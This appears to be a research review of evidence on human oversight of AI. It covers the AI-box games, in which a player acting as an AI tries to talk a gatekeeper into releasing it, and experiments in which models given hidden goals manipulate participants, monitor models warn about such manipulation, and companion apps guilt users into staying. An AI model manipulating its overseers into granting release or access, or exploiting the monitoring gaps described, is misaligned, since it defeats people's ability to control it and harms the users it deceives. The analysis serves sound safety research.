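|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed minimum time | AI player |
| The AI player cannot lose before that time is up, and can continue afterwards if the gatekeeper agrees | AI player |
| The gatekeeper may not consult real friends or make the AI player face an imaginary committee | AI player |
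| The AI player supplies the results of any test of the AI, and decides how it was built | AI player |
| The AI player may lie | AI player |
| The gatekeeper may refuse without a reason and drop out of character | Gatekeeper |
| Only a knowing and voluntary release counts, so tricks and partial access do not | Gatekeeper |
| The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the game | Gatekeeper |
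| The gatekeeper has the final word in disputes about the rules | Gatekeeper |

The strength of the rules on each side matters more than their number. The gatekeeper's right to refuse without a reason is very strong, because it limits what the AI player can gain from most of the other rules. If the AI player reports that the AI has passed every safety test, the gatekeeper has to accept this as a fact of the story, but the protocol explicitly allows him to say that he doesn't care.

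The rule about test results is more of a problem for a gatekeeper who takes the story seriously. Suppose he asks his engineers to examine the AI, and the AI player answers that they found it safe. Within the story, releasing it may then be a reasonable response to the evidence he has under the rules, but he would still count as having given way. Yudkowsky's reason for the rule is that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. That may be true, but the experiment then assumes that tests would fail, so it can't show whether they would.

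The rules also keep the gatekeeper from leaving early. A critic in the forum thread *AI box experiment are people still interested* objects that a real AI which behaved outrageously would be shut down, while a gatekeeper who disengages loses "thanks to the rules". A gatekeeper who badly wants to stop before the time is up must either release the AI or break the agreement, whereas a real overseer could just leave. The gatekeeper might therefore release the AI to end the session, whether or not he wants it to be free.

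The ban on advice similarly favors the AI player. In a discussion of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of another game, one reader said he would respond to a real AI by thinking over its arguments overnight and asking other clever people about them. The rules do not allow this. A gatekeeper can ask for a week to think, but the AI player can just say that the week has passed.

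Having only one gatekeeper can also make the AI player's task harder. If any of several people could release the AI, it would need to persuade only the most easily persuaded of them. Yudkowsky excludes a night janitor with a mobile phone because he wanted to test someone with the authority to release the AI. The rule favours the AI player only compared with an organisation in which several people must agree to the release.

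### Is the result foregone, and for which claim?

Yudkowsky set out to refute the claim that nothing anyone could say would make a determined gatekeeper release the AI. The rules tend to favour the gatekeeper here, because the gatekeeper can keep refusing until time runs out. If the claim is true, releases should therefore be very rare, and a genuine release would be strong evidence against it.

Outsiders' surprise at the results also suggests that the rules did not obviously force a release. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes forum users who were baffled by the first two results. One wrote that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, the computer scientist Hal Finney (2002) said he would never have believed that two hours of conversation could change the minds of people who seemed so firmly committed. These reactions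 may not be representative, since people who found the results unsurprising had less reason to write.

A neutral control would probably support this conclusion too. Unlike the hiring role-play, the AI-box experiment has no option that people would pick half the time by chance. If the AI player asked to be released and then chatted about the weather, we would expect almost every gatekeeper to refuse. No one seems to have tried such a control, but it would be worth doing because it would also reveal gatekeepers who were willing to release the AI whatever it said.

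The claim about a transhuman AI is harder to test this way. If the gatekeeper releases a human player, that gives the claim a good deal of support, on the reasoning that a more capable mind could do at least as well. A refusal is only weak evidence against it, because the human player may not have been good enough. This limitation comes from using a human player and would remain even if every rule were fair.

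The rules of the AI-box experiment do decide the outcome when the claim being tested is that people cannot contain an AI even with good precautions. They remove the main precautions an organisation would add, which are a committee, a second opinion, an independent test and the right to walk away. A lone gatekeeper without these would be about equally likely to release the AI whether or not a well-run laboratory could contain it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result is almost no evidence for the claim.

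In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, a user called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way. He thought this was because they have to persuade a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyal guards, not just one person. Byzantine Laser expected gatekeepers to give way much less often if two or three of them worked together. Prisoners are not superintelligent, so the comparison does not show that a prison could hold an AI, but it does show that a prison can hold people even when one of its guards could be persuaded.

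On his own page, Yudkowsky suggests several variants that would help to settle this, each changing one rule. In one, the AI player has to persuade a whole committee or a majority of it. In another, the gatekeeper can physically release the AI but has no right to do so. In a third, the AI wins if it gets the gatekeeper to accept a harmful gift, and an independent judge decides whether it has. Yudkowsky said that he did not have the time to run them.

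### Later games

Yudkowsky played three more games after people offered him thousands of dollars to persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. He writes that these gatekeepers seemed more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them.

Five games are too few to show that his success depended on low stakes, even though he won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes ones. If the stakes made no difference and three of the five games ended in release, both low-stakes games would be among those three 30% of the time.

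Another player, who writes as Tuxedage, described two defeats in 2013. Both gatekeepers had been among the highest bidders for a game. They paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if Tuxedage won. The original rule let the AI player decide the background facts. One gatekeeper, Alexei, worried that the AI player could win easily by inventing a convenient story, so the two agreed to let the gatekeeper decide the facts instead. Alexei held out for two and a half hours, and believed afterwards that he would have lost under the original rule.

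This is a rare case of players changing a single important rule, but it cannot show what effect the change had, because Tuxedage also lost the game played with the rule unchanged. That game lasted five hours, and the gatekeeper attributed his win partly to having read Tuxedage's accounts of earlier games. Knowing how a manipulator works may have helped him, as it would help a trained overseer.

*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game in which the gatekeeper kept answering that a test was illegal or that he had to check with someone. The AI player said this made everything take three times as long, and lost after two hours and 20 minutes. By then the AI had gained access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and secured the release of nanobots it had designed. None of this counted, because the gatekeeper had not formally let the AI out. The rule favours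 the human here, and it makes the result a misleading measure of whether an overseer kept control.

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) reports a more surprising result. Datawitch released the AI after about four hours, despite having thought it impossible to lose to someone who was not superintelligent and having planned to refuse even if the AI player's arguments were right. No money was at stake. The AI player, known as Ra, lived in the same home but played from another room.

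By then the two-hour minimum had long passed, and Datawitch could have ended the game and won at any time. The no-exit rule therefore cannot directly explain this release. It may have contributed by wearing Datawitch down during the first two hours, since Datawitch describes the game as exhausting. But anyone who attributes every release to the rules must explain why Datawitch went on talking voluntarily for two hours and then gave way.

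The results described in these accounts are as follows.

| AI player | Games | Releases | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, first two games | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Thousands of dollars |
| Tuxedage | 6 | 3 | In two of the losses, $300 to play and $750 for a release |
| The player in *I played as AI in AI box* | 1 | 0 | Not stated |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | No money |

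Gatekeepers released the AI in seven of these 13 games. If the accounts are accurate, they support the claim that this can happen. But no one knows how many other games there have been, so it would be wrong to infer that it happens about half the time.

### Games that no one reported

A gatekeeper who refuses for two hours, as everyone expected, has little to write about, so such wins may go unreported. One commenter on Datawitch's account wondered about this bias, having "predictably" won as a gatekeeper without reporting it. Another mentioned an easy win as a gatekeeper against a friend in about 2015. A commenter on the frustrating game claimed to be undefeated but did not say in how many games.

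Alexei's experience shows how such reporting can mislead. He challenged Tuxedage because he was surprised that so many AI players had won, and then learned that only three people had ever won as the AI.

To illustrate how much the missing games could matter, suppose a gatekeeper releases the AI with probability 0.6 if people are easily persuaded and 0.1 if they are not. Each release then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and each refusal a ratio of about 0.44, so a little over two refusals cancel one release. With seven releases and six refusals on record, about ten unreported refusals would cancel the evidence that people are easily persuaded. One genuine release would still show that some people can be persuaded.

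A partial remedy in Yudkowsky's protocol is to announce each game and its stakes publicly before playing. Anyone could then count the announcements and look for missing results. Datawitch and Ra did not do this, although they told some friends and agreed beforehand to publish an account.

The players are also unusual. At first Yudkowsky accepted only people who favoured keeping a transhuman AI in a box and said they could not imagine one persuading them. Choosing these people was a sensible way to refute their claim, but it tells us less about trained staff, who may be less confident and less interested in the game. Later gatekeepers took part because they were curious, wanted to prove a point or could afford the price. Tuxedage noted that his gatekeepers, unlike Yudkowsky's first ones, already believed they could lose to a real AI.

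### Secrecy and outside reasons for conceding

Neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except the result, unless both agree. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that he did not want people to read the transcript and decide that it would not have convinced them. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to persuade themselves that it could not happen to them.

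That is a reasonable worry, since people do overestimate their own resistance, as the women who imagined a harassing job interview did. But secrecy also prevents valid objections that a reader of the transcript might raise. The gatekeeper may have misunderstood a rule, or the AI player may have relied on something that would not exist outside the game.

A better argument for secrecy is that publishing the transcript could change how the gatekeeper behaves. Datawitch said many things in the game that they would not have wanted to publish, and thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. One commenter added that a public transcript would give gatekeepers a strong reason to refuse, because they would not want to be known as the person who let the AI out.

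The most serious doubt is that gatekeepers may have released the AI for reasons outside the story. Someone who wants the public to take AI risk more seriously might concede because a release makes a better warning than a refusal. Finney raised the question of motive in July 2002, asking what consequences the gatekeepers had imagined would follow if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He suggested that other people question each gatekeeper publicly before the game, so that readers could judge how committed the gatekeeper was.

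A payment of $10 or $20 is too small to rule out such motives. Larger sums help only if the gatekeeper minds losing them. In Alexei's game, the winnings were to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports Yudkowsky's work on AI. For a gatekeeper who already wanted to support the institute, losing $750 would have been much like donating it.

Yudkowsky denies that he bribed anyone or otherwise broke the spirit of the experiment. His two defeats in expensive games make it unlikely that the whole series was staged, since someone who could arrange the results would probably not have chosen to lose those games. An individual gatekeeper could still have conceded for a private reason, perhaps one Yudkowsky didn't know about.

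How much this doubt matters depends on how often gatekeepers concede for outside reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we would hear of a release in 40% of games if words alone can persuade determined gatekeepers. If words alone cannot, every reported release must have some other cause. If outside reasons lead to a release in one game in 100, a reported release has a likelihood ratio of about 40. If they do so in one game in ten, the ratio is only about 4. Because the conversations are secret, readers have no good way to choose between these rates.

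A commenter on Datawitch's account suggested, as a compromise, that a trusted third party read the conversation and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe or whether the gatekeeper had conceded to promote AI safety. Something like this happened in Tuxedage's anonymous game, when Alexei read the log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. But Alexei had just played against Tuxedage himself. The gatekeeper also won the anonymous game, so the check did not help with the releases that people find hard to believe.

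Yudkowsky's page says that although he sometimes calls the games an experiment or a simulation, the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". Arenamontanus knew some of the people involved and considered them sincere, but still wanted someone to run the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

### A human player as a stand-in for an AI

Defenders of the experiment reply that the AI player is at a great disadvantage compared with a real AI. Datawitch points out that a gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, whereas someone guarding a real AI might have to hold out every working day. The player is also an ordinary human and can win only if the gatekeeper agrees to a release. Datawitch argues that if players sometimes succeed anyway, this is at least weak evidence that a superintelligent AI could.

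This is a good argument about time and skill, but the human player also has advantages a real AI might lack. A real AI could not simply announce that it had passed its tests, unless it had already deceived the people who ran them. Ra also knew Datawitch well, though Datawitch thinks an AI with access to a person's private messages could know them just as well.

Above all, the gatekeeper knows that a release will harm no one. Another commenter on Datawitch's account expected to hold out much longer if a real AI might end the world than if only $25 and some standing on the internet were at stake. He may be right, but gatekeepers are often wrong about how well they will resist, and a real AI might have something valuable to offer in exchange for its release. Some of these differences make release more likely with a real AI and others make it less likely, and no one has measured them, so we cannot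 treat the rate of release in the game as a minimum for real AI systems.

The same argument limits what we can learn from gatekeepers who win. Alexei thought Tuxedage had a 2% chance of persuading him, the anonymous gatekeeper put it below 1%, and both won. Afterwards, both said that Tuxedage could persuade most ordinary people, and Alexei concluded that being unable to think of a convincing argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. Tuxedage wondered whether they were impressed partly because they had paid so much to play. Either way, two wins against a human player are very little evidence that the same people could resist a more capable AI.

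The box has become a less realistic picture of how companies treat their AI systems. Datawitch notes that OpenAI and Google gave theirs internet access within months of launch. But one commenter argued that the game is still relevant to people who read a model's output and decide whether the model is safe to release. He thinks many of them are too confident that no one could persuade them to approve a model wrongly. The AI-box games give these people a reason to be less confident, but not an estimate of how often they would fail.

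## Experiments in which people deal with a real AI model

In the AI-box games, a person played the AI, and nobody could tell how accurately. Newer experiments avoid this problem by having participants talk to a real language model. But the job the AI advises on is still usually fictional, and little depends on the participants' decisions.

In most of these experiments, researchers also staged part of the AI's behavior by giving the model a hidden goal and instructing it to pursue that goal in conversation. The results can show how well a model manipulates people when told to, but not how often it would try to do so without instructions. In an early study of this kind, which Anthropic ran in 2024, participants' mistakes may have come from apathy or too much trust in the model.

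Google DeepMind's study, by Akbulut and colleagues, and the hiring experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues both gave the model a hidden goal. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) scripted manipulative messages into ordinary planning tasks. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked people to check a model's answers and used no manipulator. The table compares what participants in the four studies believed, what they could lose and whether they oversaw the AI.

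| Participants' task | What they believed | What they could lose | Whether they oversaw the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view on a policy, investment or supplement (Google DeepMind) | That the platforms and campaign groups were real | Part of a small bonus | No, they took its advice |
| Hiring, investing, pitching a strategy and granting file access (hiring experiment) | That the decisions were fictional, but the advisers might be honest | No real stake | Only when a coding agent asked for access to files |
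| Planning a trip and a presentation (*AI Watchdog*) | That the trip and presentation were fictional | No real stake | No, but they could flag its messages |
| Checking answers about law, surgery and translation (*Confirmation bias*) | That the model was usually right but sometimes wrong, which was true | For some, a bonus for each correct answer | Yes, they judged its answers |

None of these studies combined a manipulative AI, a participant whose main task was to check it, and a real loss if the participant failed. The file-access scenario comes closest, but its participants had no files of their own at risk.

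### Google DeepMind's study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds of them then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the rest read information cards. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it, one of which could cost them money.

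The policy experiments were the least fictional. Participants discussed a real question in their own country, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public, and many presumably had views on it already. Only the campaign groups they could support were made up. In the finance experiments, participants thought they were testing an investment platform and divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they thought they were testing a health platform and compared two supplements, one of which worked better but had a greater risk of side effects.

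The researchers used bonuses to make these choices matter to participants. In the policy experiments, American participants could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group that shared their final opinion. In the health experiments, they could exchange some of their bonus for a trial supply of the supplement they preferred. In the finance experiments, they received an extra $1 and could keep it or stake it on their chosen mix of funds. They believed that a replay of past market data would then double the stake, return it or halve it. Participants learned only at the end that there was no replay and no campaign group to receive the donations.

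The study was therefore closer to a deception experiment than to a role-play, at least when participants decided what to do with the bonus. The sums were small, but as far as participants knew, the money was theirs. The $1,000, however, was imaginary, so participants risked no real money by following the AI's advice to move it into the risky fund.

Participants also had to stay in the same browser window throughout, because otherwise they might have looked up the campaign groups and found nothing. This rule also applied to people who read the cards, so it can't explain why the AI did better than the cards. But it stopped participants from looking things up elsewhere, which is one of the main defences against a misleading adviser.

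### What the AI added to one-sided reading

Each participant in the control group saw only information cards that favoured one side. The researchers presented the cards as summaries of search results, analysts' opinions or reviews from a focus group. The comparison therefore shows how much more a one-sided AI changes people's minds than one-sided reading does. No participants talked to a balanced AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from having a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in the finance experiments, talking to the model may have helped people engage with technical details that the cards left unclear.

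Both versions of the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to favour the risky fund. The researchers told one version to use particular manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear. They gave the other the goal without these cues, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's raw counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. "Became more certain" covers people who began neutral or on the same side and then moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The first action was signing a petition or asking to speak to a professional adviser.

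| Outcome | Domain | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| | Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| | Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Became more certain | Policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| | Finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| | Health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Took the first action | Policy | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| | Finance | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| | Health | 20 | 21 | 21 |
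| Committed money | Policy | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| | Finance | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| | Health | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In finance, both versions of the AI significantly outperformed the cards on every outcome except requests to see a financial adviser, and in policy on every outcome except donations. In health, the AI beat the cards on only one outcome: the version told to manipulate made more people change sides. Fewer people became more certain with the version given only a goal than with the cards.

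The AI changed opinions more than it changed what people did with their money. In finance, the manipulative version raised the share who changed sides by 30 percentage points, but raised the share who staked their bonus by only 10. Having something to lose may have made people more careful, but someone can also be convinced that a fund is good and still prefer a certain dollar to a gamble. An overseer's approval is an action, so changes in what people did are better evidence about it than changes in their stated opinions.

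The ranking of the domains depends heavily on how well the cards worked. The manipulative AI made 49% of the eligible people more certain in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health. Finance looks like the AI's greatest success on this outcome only because the finance cards made just 17% more certain. For changes of side, finance ranks first both against the cards and on the AI's own rate.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, and suggest that participants may have found focus-group reviews more appealing than analysts' opinions. The model also seems to have been a worse conversation partner on health. Participants who talked to the manipulative version rated its helpfulness at an average of 3.2 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.2 in policy, and found it more repetitive in health. The researchers think safety training on health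 topics may have made the model stick more closely to its instructions. If so, the result partly reflects one developer's safeguards, and a different model might do better.

### Why more manipulative messages did not reliably succeed more often

In the policy experiments, a language model checked the AI's messages for eight kinds of manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of the messages from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the version given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes.

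Ordinary argument may have caused most of the persuasion. Both versions argued for one side, and even the version told to manipulate used no detected manipulative cue in about 70% of its messages. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research by Kobi Hackenburg and others, who found that political persuasion by AI depended mainly on how much factual information the messages contained. If an AI gives someone many true points in favour of one policy, frightening them as well may add little.

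Some cues may also have backfired. Participants were less likely to change their opinions when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it attacked another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. If some cues help and others hurt, a model that uses more of all of them may be no more persuasive overall. However, the researchers did not vary the cues one at a time. A model may appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting, in which case the appeals would be associated with failure without causing it.

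The count of cues was also imprecise. The language model that counted them was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on a harder set, and its judgements agreed only weakly with those of experts on a sample from that set. Such errors make any real link between cues and success harder to detect.

Instructions to manipulate may still make a difference. In policy, the data are compatible with the manipulative version doing anywhere from about 3 points worse to about 10 points better at getting people to change sides. It also did significantly better than the other version in three of the 12 comparisons across all domains, once in finance and twice in health. The largest gap was in health, where it made 55% change sides compared with 41%. But the researchers counted cues only in policy, so we don't know whether the cues caused that gap. The manipulative version may simply have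 been better at conversation, since participants also rated it as more helpful on health.

Anyone who monitors an AI's messages for manipulative language should therefore not treat a low count as evidence that the AI has little influence. They would also have to measure people's decisions.

### Differences between countries

Results differed between countries on all four outcomes in all three domains. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, participants in India were more likely to take both kinds of action, even though fewer of them became more certain of their opinions. So the people who act on an AI's advice are not always the ones whose opinions it has strengthened.

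These comparisons combine the people who talked to the AI with those who read cards. They show that people in different countries responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not that the AI had a greater effect in one country than in another. Participants also considered different policies in each country: farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers in India, and private schools, high-speed rail and facial recognition in the UK. Any difference between the countries in the policy experiments could therefore be due to the questions.

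The study still gives a good reason not to apply a rate measured in one country to people in another. Most experiments on AI influence have used British or American participants, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, but an AI company's overseers may work anywhere.

### Why a success rate needs a baseline

The information cards let us estimate how many people the AI influenced, which a success rate alone does not. In a hypothetical example, 65% of participants choose what a manipulator wants, and 45% of a comparison group choose the same thing without a manipulator. The manipulator's effect is 20 percentage points, because 45% would have made that choice anyway.

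Without the manipulator, 55% of people would not have chosen the option it promoted. The manipulator changed the decisions of 20 out of every 55 of these people, or about 36%.

The 36% is right only if the manipulator pushes nobody the other way. Suppose that out of every 100 people, it annoys five of the 45 who already agreed with it into choosing the opposite. To reach 65, it must win over 25 of the other 55, or about 45%. Comparing two groups cannot show how many people moved in each direction, because nobody takes part both with and without the manipulator. The net effect is 20 points in either case.

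The same calculation for the people who changed sides in Google DeepMind's study shows how much a success rate can mislead. It compares the cards with the AI that was told to manipulate, and again assumes that this AI pushed nobody the other way.

| Domain | Changed sides with the AI | Changed sides with the cards | Difference in points | Share of the remaining people won over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
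| Policy | 49% | 31% | 18 | 26% |
| Finance | 65% | 35% | 30 | 46% |
| Health | 55% | 46% | 9 | 16% |

The AI had a higher success rate in health than in policy, but measured against the cards, it was only about half as effective in health as in policy. Because the cards were themselves one-sided, this comparison shows the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided reading. Its effect compared with no information at all could well be larger.

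### The baseline in the hiring experiment

The experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues had a success rate of 65.4%, almost the same as the 65% in Google DeepMind's finance experiments. But it had no comparable baseline, so we cannot use its success rate to estimate an effect.

Wachowiak and colleagues compare the manipulative AI with an honest one, which helped participants towards the better decision. Each of the 120 participants talked to two advisers of each kind, so there were 240 manipulative conversations. The researchers report how much warnings reduced the honest adviser's success with people, but not how often it succeeded. They had predicted that a manipulative AI could bias people's decisions, but the statistical tests they describe compare people with and without warnings, and personalised manipulation with ordinary manipulation.

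Even a full set of results for the honest adviser would be the wrong baseline for measuring how well people resist manipulation, because an honest adviser also influences people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of people choose the weaker candidate without any advice, 20% do so after talking to an honest adviser and 65% after talking to a manipulative one. The two advisers differ by 45 points, but the manipulation accounts for only 20 of them, the increase over people who had no advice. The other 25 points come from the honest adviser helping people choose better. The full 45-point difference would still matter to someone deciding whether to replace an honest AI with a possibly manipulative one.

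A suitable control group would read the same job description and profiles, then choose without an adviser. A second control group could talk to an AI that answers factual questions but recommends nobody.

Even without control groups, we can use chance as a rough baseline. Someone choosing at random would pick the weaker of two candidates half the time, but would pick the one fund that the dishonest broker wanted to sell only a third of the time. Participants also had information that pointed to a better choice, so without manipulation they should have picked these options even less often. The manipulation therefore probably had a substantial effect, though a control group would have been needed to test this. The effect was probably larger in the investment scenario, because the AI's success rates without warnings were similar across the scenarios.

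### What the warnings changed

The warnings came from a second language model, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a "warden". It read the conversation and could send the participant private advice, but it could not block messages or make the decision. The manipulative AI succeeded 30.4% of the time when participants had a warden, 35 percentage points less often than without one. The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so this comparison is sound.

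Success rates fell by 45 points in the investment scenario, 39 points for file access and 38 points for the board pitch, in which participants chose between a bold business strategy and a safer one. The 19-point fall in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant. Each scenario had, on average, only about 30 conversations with a warden and 30 without, so the differences between scenarios are uncertain.

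We cannot infer from the fall of 35 points how much of the original 65.4% was due to manipulation, because the warden did more than point manipulation out. In one case, it told a participant to stick to his calculations because they identified the best fund. Such advice would help someone who was bad at arithmetic, whether or not the broker had misled him. Wachowiak and colleagues say they do not yet know whether people responded to the warden's presence, to its raising an alarm or to the content of its advice.

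The warden also reduced honest advisers' success by an average of 8.6 points. When participants discussed the strengths and weaknesses of two candidates with an honest consultant, the warden often mistook the discussion for an attempt to steer them. In the file-access scenario, some of the apparent harm reflected participants' good judgement. Those with a warden often offered the honest agent a narrower alternative, such as uploading the one file it needed instead of opening a whole folder. A competent overseer might well do the same, but the experiment counted this as a failure for the honest agent because the participant had not granted the requested access.

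Counting each decision as a success or a failure hides partial concessions, such as when an overseer approves a safer version of a request. A study that records what access people grant, and not just whether they agree, would capture these.

In one of each participant's two manipulative conversations, the researchers also gave the AI that person's personality scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. This did not significantly improve the AI's success in any scenario. The effect ranged from a 19-point drop in hiring to a 20-point gain in the board pitch, so the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

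### AI Watchdog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings in less obviously suspicious conversations. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot, and scripted ten manipulative moments into each person's 28 exchanges. In one, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. Participants who received no warnings followed the AI's suggestion 71.7% of the time. The rate was 53.7% when an animated dog barked and showed a warning that participants could dismiss. For the hotel suggestion, the rate fell from 50% to 13%. Requiring people to write a reply to the warning did not help significantly, and neither did teaching them about manipulation beforehand.

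All five groups received the manipulative messages, so this study also lacks a baseline without a manipulator. That matters because some of the suggestions may have been sensible. When the script called for flattery, for example, the chatbot complimented the participant and then made a suggestion, and participants accepted 77% of these suggestions. Without a group that received the same suggestions but no compliments, we can't tell whether the flattery had any effect. The hotel is a better test because participants could look up the ratings and prices.

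Every participant had a button for flagging manipulative messages, which might have made them suspicious. Yet 80% never flagged a scripted message, and those who saw the dismissable warnings did not report being more aware of manipulation than the others. A person can therefore resist a manipulative suggestion without reporting it. An organisation that uses staff reports to estimate how often an AI tries to manipulate its staff may miss most of the attempts.

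### Manipulation by commercial apps

In the studies described so far, researchers had instructed the models to manipulate people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked for manipulation in products people already use, by examining how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. Companion apps offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and many earn more money the longer a user stays.

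Researchers used GPT-4o to write the user's side of 1,200 conversations with AI apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. The most-downloaded apps replied with an emotionally manipulative message in 37% of cases, for example one that could make a person feel guilty for leaving. The researchers hadn't asked for these messages, so they are evidence of how often such products manipulate users, although the study tested only goodbyes and used an artificial user.

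People do say goodbye to chatbots in real life. In records from three chatbots, one of which was also among the six apps, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. The rate exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested similar messages on 3,300 American adults. In controlled chats, manipulative replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because people normally do very little after saying goodbye, so a large multiple can mean only a few extra messages. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they enjoyed the conversation. Staying to argue gives the app's owner what it wants, but an overseer who argues with an AI has not approved anything.

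De Freitas and colleagues also asked people to imagine themselves in such a situation, and in their final experiment they measured intentions, such as whether people would stop using the app. The most needy or coercive messages led to the worst reactions. These answers show what people think they would do, which is weaker evidence than the controlled chats because people tend to overestimate how firmly they would object, as the women who imagined a harassing job interview did. The audit of the apps supports a separate claim, that commercial AI systems send manipulative messages.

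### Judging a model that is sometimes wrong

The participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues were the closest to real overseers, because they had to decide whether a model's answers were right. The questions were real, the participants knew that the model made mistakes, and nobody had told the model to mislead them. The study shows how people fail at oversight even without a manipulator.

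In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to GPT-3.5 and 71% afterwards. The model on its own was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its answers.

Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong. Participants failed to reach the right answer in 120 of these 192 cases (about 63%), which is close to the manipulative AI's success rate in the hiring experiment. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and some participants would have been wrong without any help. But the result shows that a high rate of bad decisions is not by itself a sign of manipulation. People who lack the knowledge to check an answer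 may accept a wrong one from a model that has no hidden goal.

Half the participants also read arguments from the model for both answers before they talked to it. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers and paid them at least $840 each to work through 48 questions over several weeks. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking it online without using other AI systems. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

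After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, no better than if they had accepted every answer from the model. The research also made them more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the work, quotes some participants' explanations, including one from a participant who found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that the AI must be right. For questions the model got wrong, experts judged that an average of only 39% of the suggested checks per question were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

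The freelancers, unlike Google DeepMind's participants, could consult outside sources, but the sources did not help them enough. This weakens the argument that real overseers would be safer because they can look things up. An overseer needs to know what evidence would show the AI to be wrong, and to recognise it when she finds it.

The experiment also offers weak evidence about the effect of stakes. The researchers recruited people in two waves and offered the second a bonus of $15 for every correct answer. Accuracy was 72% to 74% in the first wave and 74% to 75% in the second. The researchers also changed the instructions for the second wave and did not assign people to the waves at random, so this is not a proper test of the bonus. Still, people who could earn several hundred dollars were no more accurate than the model. Higher stakes may do little to help people who don't see the danger,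 like the bank customers who noticed nothing wrong until they saw a full-page warning.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful study from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and others found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The reanalysis found that, on the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered wrongly, and those who asked it nothing did best. This suggests that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. That strategy works well while people know things that the model does not. But if the model knew more than they did about every question, they would always defer to it and catch none of its mistakes.

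## Language models in place of human participants

Wachowiak and colleagues ran 16,212 conversations in which a language model played both the manipulator and the person being manipulated. They paid about $1,050 in access fees, and repeating the final runs would take less than ten hours. By comparison, the freelancers who spent weeks checking GPT-4's answers earned at least $840 each.

There is also an ethical reason to use simulated participants. Akbulut and colleagues point out that they could tell the manipulating model to behave more aggressively than would be acceptable with people, because no human participant would read its messages.

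But replacing the participant with a language model adds another step to the argument about overseers. A volunteer in a role-play knows the situation is invented, but his politeness, impatience and ignorance are his own. A language model playing an overseer isn't deceived either, and it also isn't human. We therefore have to ask whether people would act as the model does even in a role-play, before we can ask whether they would act the same way in a real situation.

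### How a simulated participant works

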